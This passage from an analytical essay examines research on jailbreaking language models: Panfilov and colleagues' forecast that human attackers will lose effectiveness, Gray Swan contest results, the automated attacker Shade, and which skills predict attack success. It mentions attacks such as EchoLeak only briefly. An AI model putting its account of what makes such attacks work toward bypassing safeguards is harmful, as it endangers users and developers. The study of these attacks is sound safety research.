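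Panfilov and colleagues give a median slope of 1.73. To apply the equation to people, they assume that a human attacker would score 0.898 on the exam, or odds of about 8.8 to 1. A target that scores 0.95 has odds of 19 to 1. The gap in log odds is 2.18 − 2.94, or about −0.77, and multiplying by 1.73 gives −1.33. The human's odds of success fall to about a quarter (e^−1.33 ≈ 0.26) of what they would be against a target with the same score as the human.

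Calculating a success rate from those odds requires *b*, but the paper's values for it are hard to interpret. The paper gives a median of −0.79. If that is the constant in the equation above, a human would succeed with 31% of requests against an equal target and 11% against the stronger one. But the paper's table of fits for individual targets has a positive constant for 19 of the 23 targets that aren't outliers, so their median must be positive. A positive constant also means that an attacker succeeds more than half the time against an equal target, which fits the paper's description of such an attacker as "highly effective".

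One way to reconcile the numbers is to suppose that −0.79 is the gap at which an attacker succeeds half the time. This is a guess about what the researchers meant, but it changes the forecast a great deal:

| Meaning of −0.79 | Human against a target scoring 0.898 | Human against a target scoring 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| The constant *b* | 31% | 11% |
| The gap at which half the requests succeed | 80% | 51% |

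If the figure is the halfway point, a target would have to score about 0.985 before a human's success rate fell to 11%. An exam may not measure ability that finely, since a few errors in the answer key would keep a perfect model below that score.

The logit makes the forecast sensitive to small errors in scores near the top of the scale. A rise in a target's score from 0.50 to 0.51 lowers an attacker's predicted odds of success by about 7%, while a rise from 0.95 to 0.96 lowers them by a third.

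### The forecast for human attackers

Models keep improving while people mostly don't, so Panfilov and colleagues expect that human attackers may become ineffective against future models. If they are right, it will matter less and less which human skills transfer.

By late 2026, human attackers had become less effective per attempt, but they could still succeed. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most resistant model in the Gray Swan contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, but even at its 0.5% attack success rate, 25 independent tries would produce at least one success about 12% of the time. Jailbreakers have also beaten some of the restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Even the lowest success rate in the table, 11%, would mean answers to five or six of the 50 requests.

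The contest also suggests a different reason for the decline, which is that a developer's work to protect a model can outweigh a large difference in ability. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted attacks far better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Haiku is small and generally less capable. Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, a co-founder of Gray Swan, similarly says in Latent Space's *Red-Teaming after Mythos* (2026) that models have not traditionally become safer just by becoming bigger, and that developers have had to train them explicitly for safety.

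The way the researchers fitted the equation creates a problem for the forecast. For any one target, the gap changes only when the attacker changes, so the slope describes what happens when attackers improve and the target stays the same. The forecast instead concerns a fixed attacker facing better and better targets, and it works only if *b* stays about the same from one generation of targets to the next. Human attackers will lose effectiveness sooner than the equation predicts if developers put more effort into safety, but they may not lose any if developers give models new abilities faster than they secure them.

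Earlier research doesn't settle whether ability alone protects a model, and *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* describes the previous results as uncertain. Ganguli and colleagues found in 2022 that larger language models resisted human red teamers better, but they compared only three sizes. In reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, even superhuman systems have remained vulnerable. In the best-known example, KataGo, a superhuman Go player, consistently lost to a program that amateurs could beat. The program was far worse at Go overall, but it had thoroughly learned one weakness and won by leading KataGo into positions it misjudged.

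The assumed human score is doubtful as well. It matches a 2020 estimate of expert accuracy on MMLU, the easier exam that MMLU-Pro builds on. "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding", the paper that introduced MMLU, based that estimate on top test-takers in each subject, with educated guesses where exam results were missing. Hardly anyone is an expert in law, chemistry and computer science at once, so a real jailbreaker would probably score much lower. Yet Tagliabue and Walls beat models that would easily outscore them on such an exam. An exam score leaves out much of what people bring to an attack, such as years of practice, methods borrowed from other attackers, and software that generates variants. People can also use AI to help them, and then their ability as attackers isn't fixed.

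### Is it the psychology?

Even if psychology scores predict which models attack well, that doesn't show that a company should hire psychologists, because models that are good at psychology tend to be good at everything. In the paper's score tables, the attackers' psychology and computer science scores have a correlation of about 0.98, where 1 would mean that either score could be calculated exactly from the other.

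Suppose three models score 40, 60 and 80 in psychology and 42, 61 and 79 in computer science, and their attack success rates are 20%, 45% and 70%. Either subject predicts success almost perfectly. To find out which one matters, a researcher would need models that are good at one and bad at the other. Such models are rare, because developers usually improve a model in all subjects at once by making it larger or training it better. Uneven knowledge is more common in people, and plenty of psychologists can't program. The study's ranking of subjects therefore depends on small differences between scores that mostly rise and fall together.

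The exam doesn't test persuasion either. A multiple-choice psychology question might involve identifying the theory that explains a described behaviour. Someone can answer correctly and still be very bad at persuading a reluctant receptionist to open a door, and many good con artists would fail the exam.

Even so, the link with social science may be real. In all four attack methods, the attacking model writes to the target in ordinary language, so anything that helps it write convincing messages helps it attack. It has no chance to find a gap in a link filter or an account with too many permissions. If social skill is ever the most important skill, it should be against a bare chatbot, but a result from that setting doesn't show what would help against Microsoft 365 Copilot, where the EchoLeak attack needed several pieces of web knowledge.

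The study could not show whether security skill predicts how well a model attacks another, because none of the reported benchmarks tests whether a model can exploit a web application or reverse-engineer a program. The researchers reported results for MMLU-Pro and its separate subjects, IFEval (which tests whether a model follows precise instructions) and GSM8k (a set of school maths problems). The computer science questions in MMLU-Pro come closest, but they test academic knowledge.

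A researcher could add scores of the missing kind to the list of predictors. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, for example, describes evaluations in reverse engineering, exploit construction and cryptography, including private challenges on which models had until recently scored near zero. However, these scores would probably correlate with the others too.

An experiment could avoid that problem by using three copies of one model, which isn't possible with people. The researcher would train the first on web exploitation and the second on persuasion, and give the third an equal amount of unrelated training. All three would then attack a bare chatbot and an application with tools and private data. Because the copies started out identical, any large difference in their results would come from the training. If the web-trained copy did better only against the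 application, that would support the idea that each skill suits a different target.

There is also reason to doubt that general ability matters as much in people as in models. A weak model may fail as an attacker because it forgets its goal halfway through a conversation or can't follow the advice it received. That may be why the attacker without special reasoning training achieved so little in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*. Almost any adult who enters a jailbreaking contest can keep a goal in mind and write a coherent message. Part of the correlation may therefore come from the weakest models lacking abilities that almost every human attacker has, and that part would do little to explain the difference between a good human attacker and an average one.

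### People against automated attackers

Comparing people and models in a direct contest avoids the need to give humans an exam score. Panfilov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kritz and colleagues in which the best AI attackers did about as well as experienced human red teamers. A year later, Gray Swan co-founder Kolter told Latent Space that Shade, a model the company trained to attack other models, had done "quite a bit better" than people in a recent competition.

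Fredrikson cautioned that the comparison covered a particular set of tasks and a fixed amount of time, and didn't think that automated attackers had reached a superhuman level. The time limit matters because software can make far more attempts than a person in the same period, so it may find more breaks even if each attempt is less likely to work. Gray Swan sells automated red teaming, and its founders gave no figures for the competition.

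In explaining how Shade became good at attacking models, Kolter says the leading general-purpose models are extremely bad at automated red teaming, mainly because their safety training makes them refuse. He thinks removing the refusals isn't enough, because an attack has to find inputs unlike those the target was trained on, and ordinary training doesn't teach a model to look for them. In his view, a good attacker needs specialised training on large amounts of data from people, who have traditionally been much better at red teaming.

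This fits only partly with the tournament, where more capable models attacked better without such training. Both findings can hold if general ability helps an attacker up to a point and practice on the particular task adds much more. Shade would then be evidence for the new-craft view, because it learned from examples of people attacking models rather than from courses in web exploitation or psychology. However, those people had backgrounds of their own, and Shade may have picked up web testers' techniques from their prompts without anyone labelling them.

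According to the same conversation, the people at the top of Gray Swan's leaderboard are often those who do this a lot. One of them is Wyatt Walls, an attorney who faked the end of an email in a way that would look familiar to a web tester.
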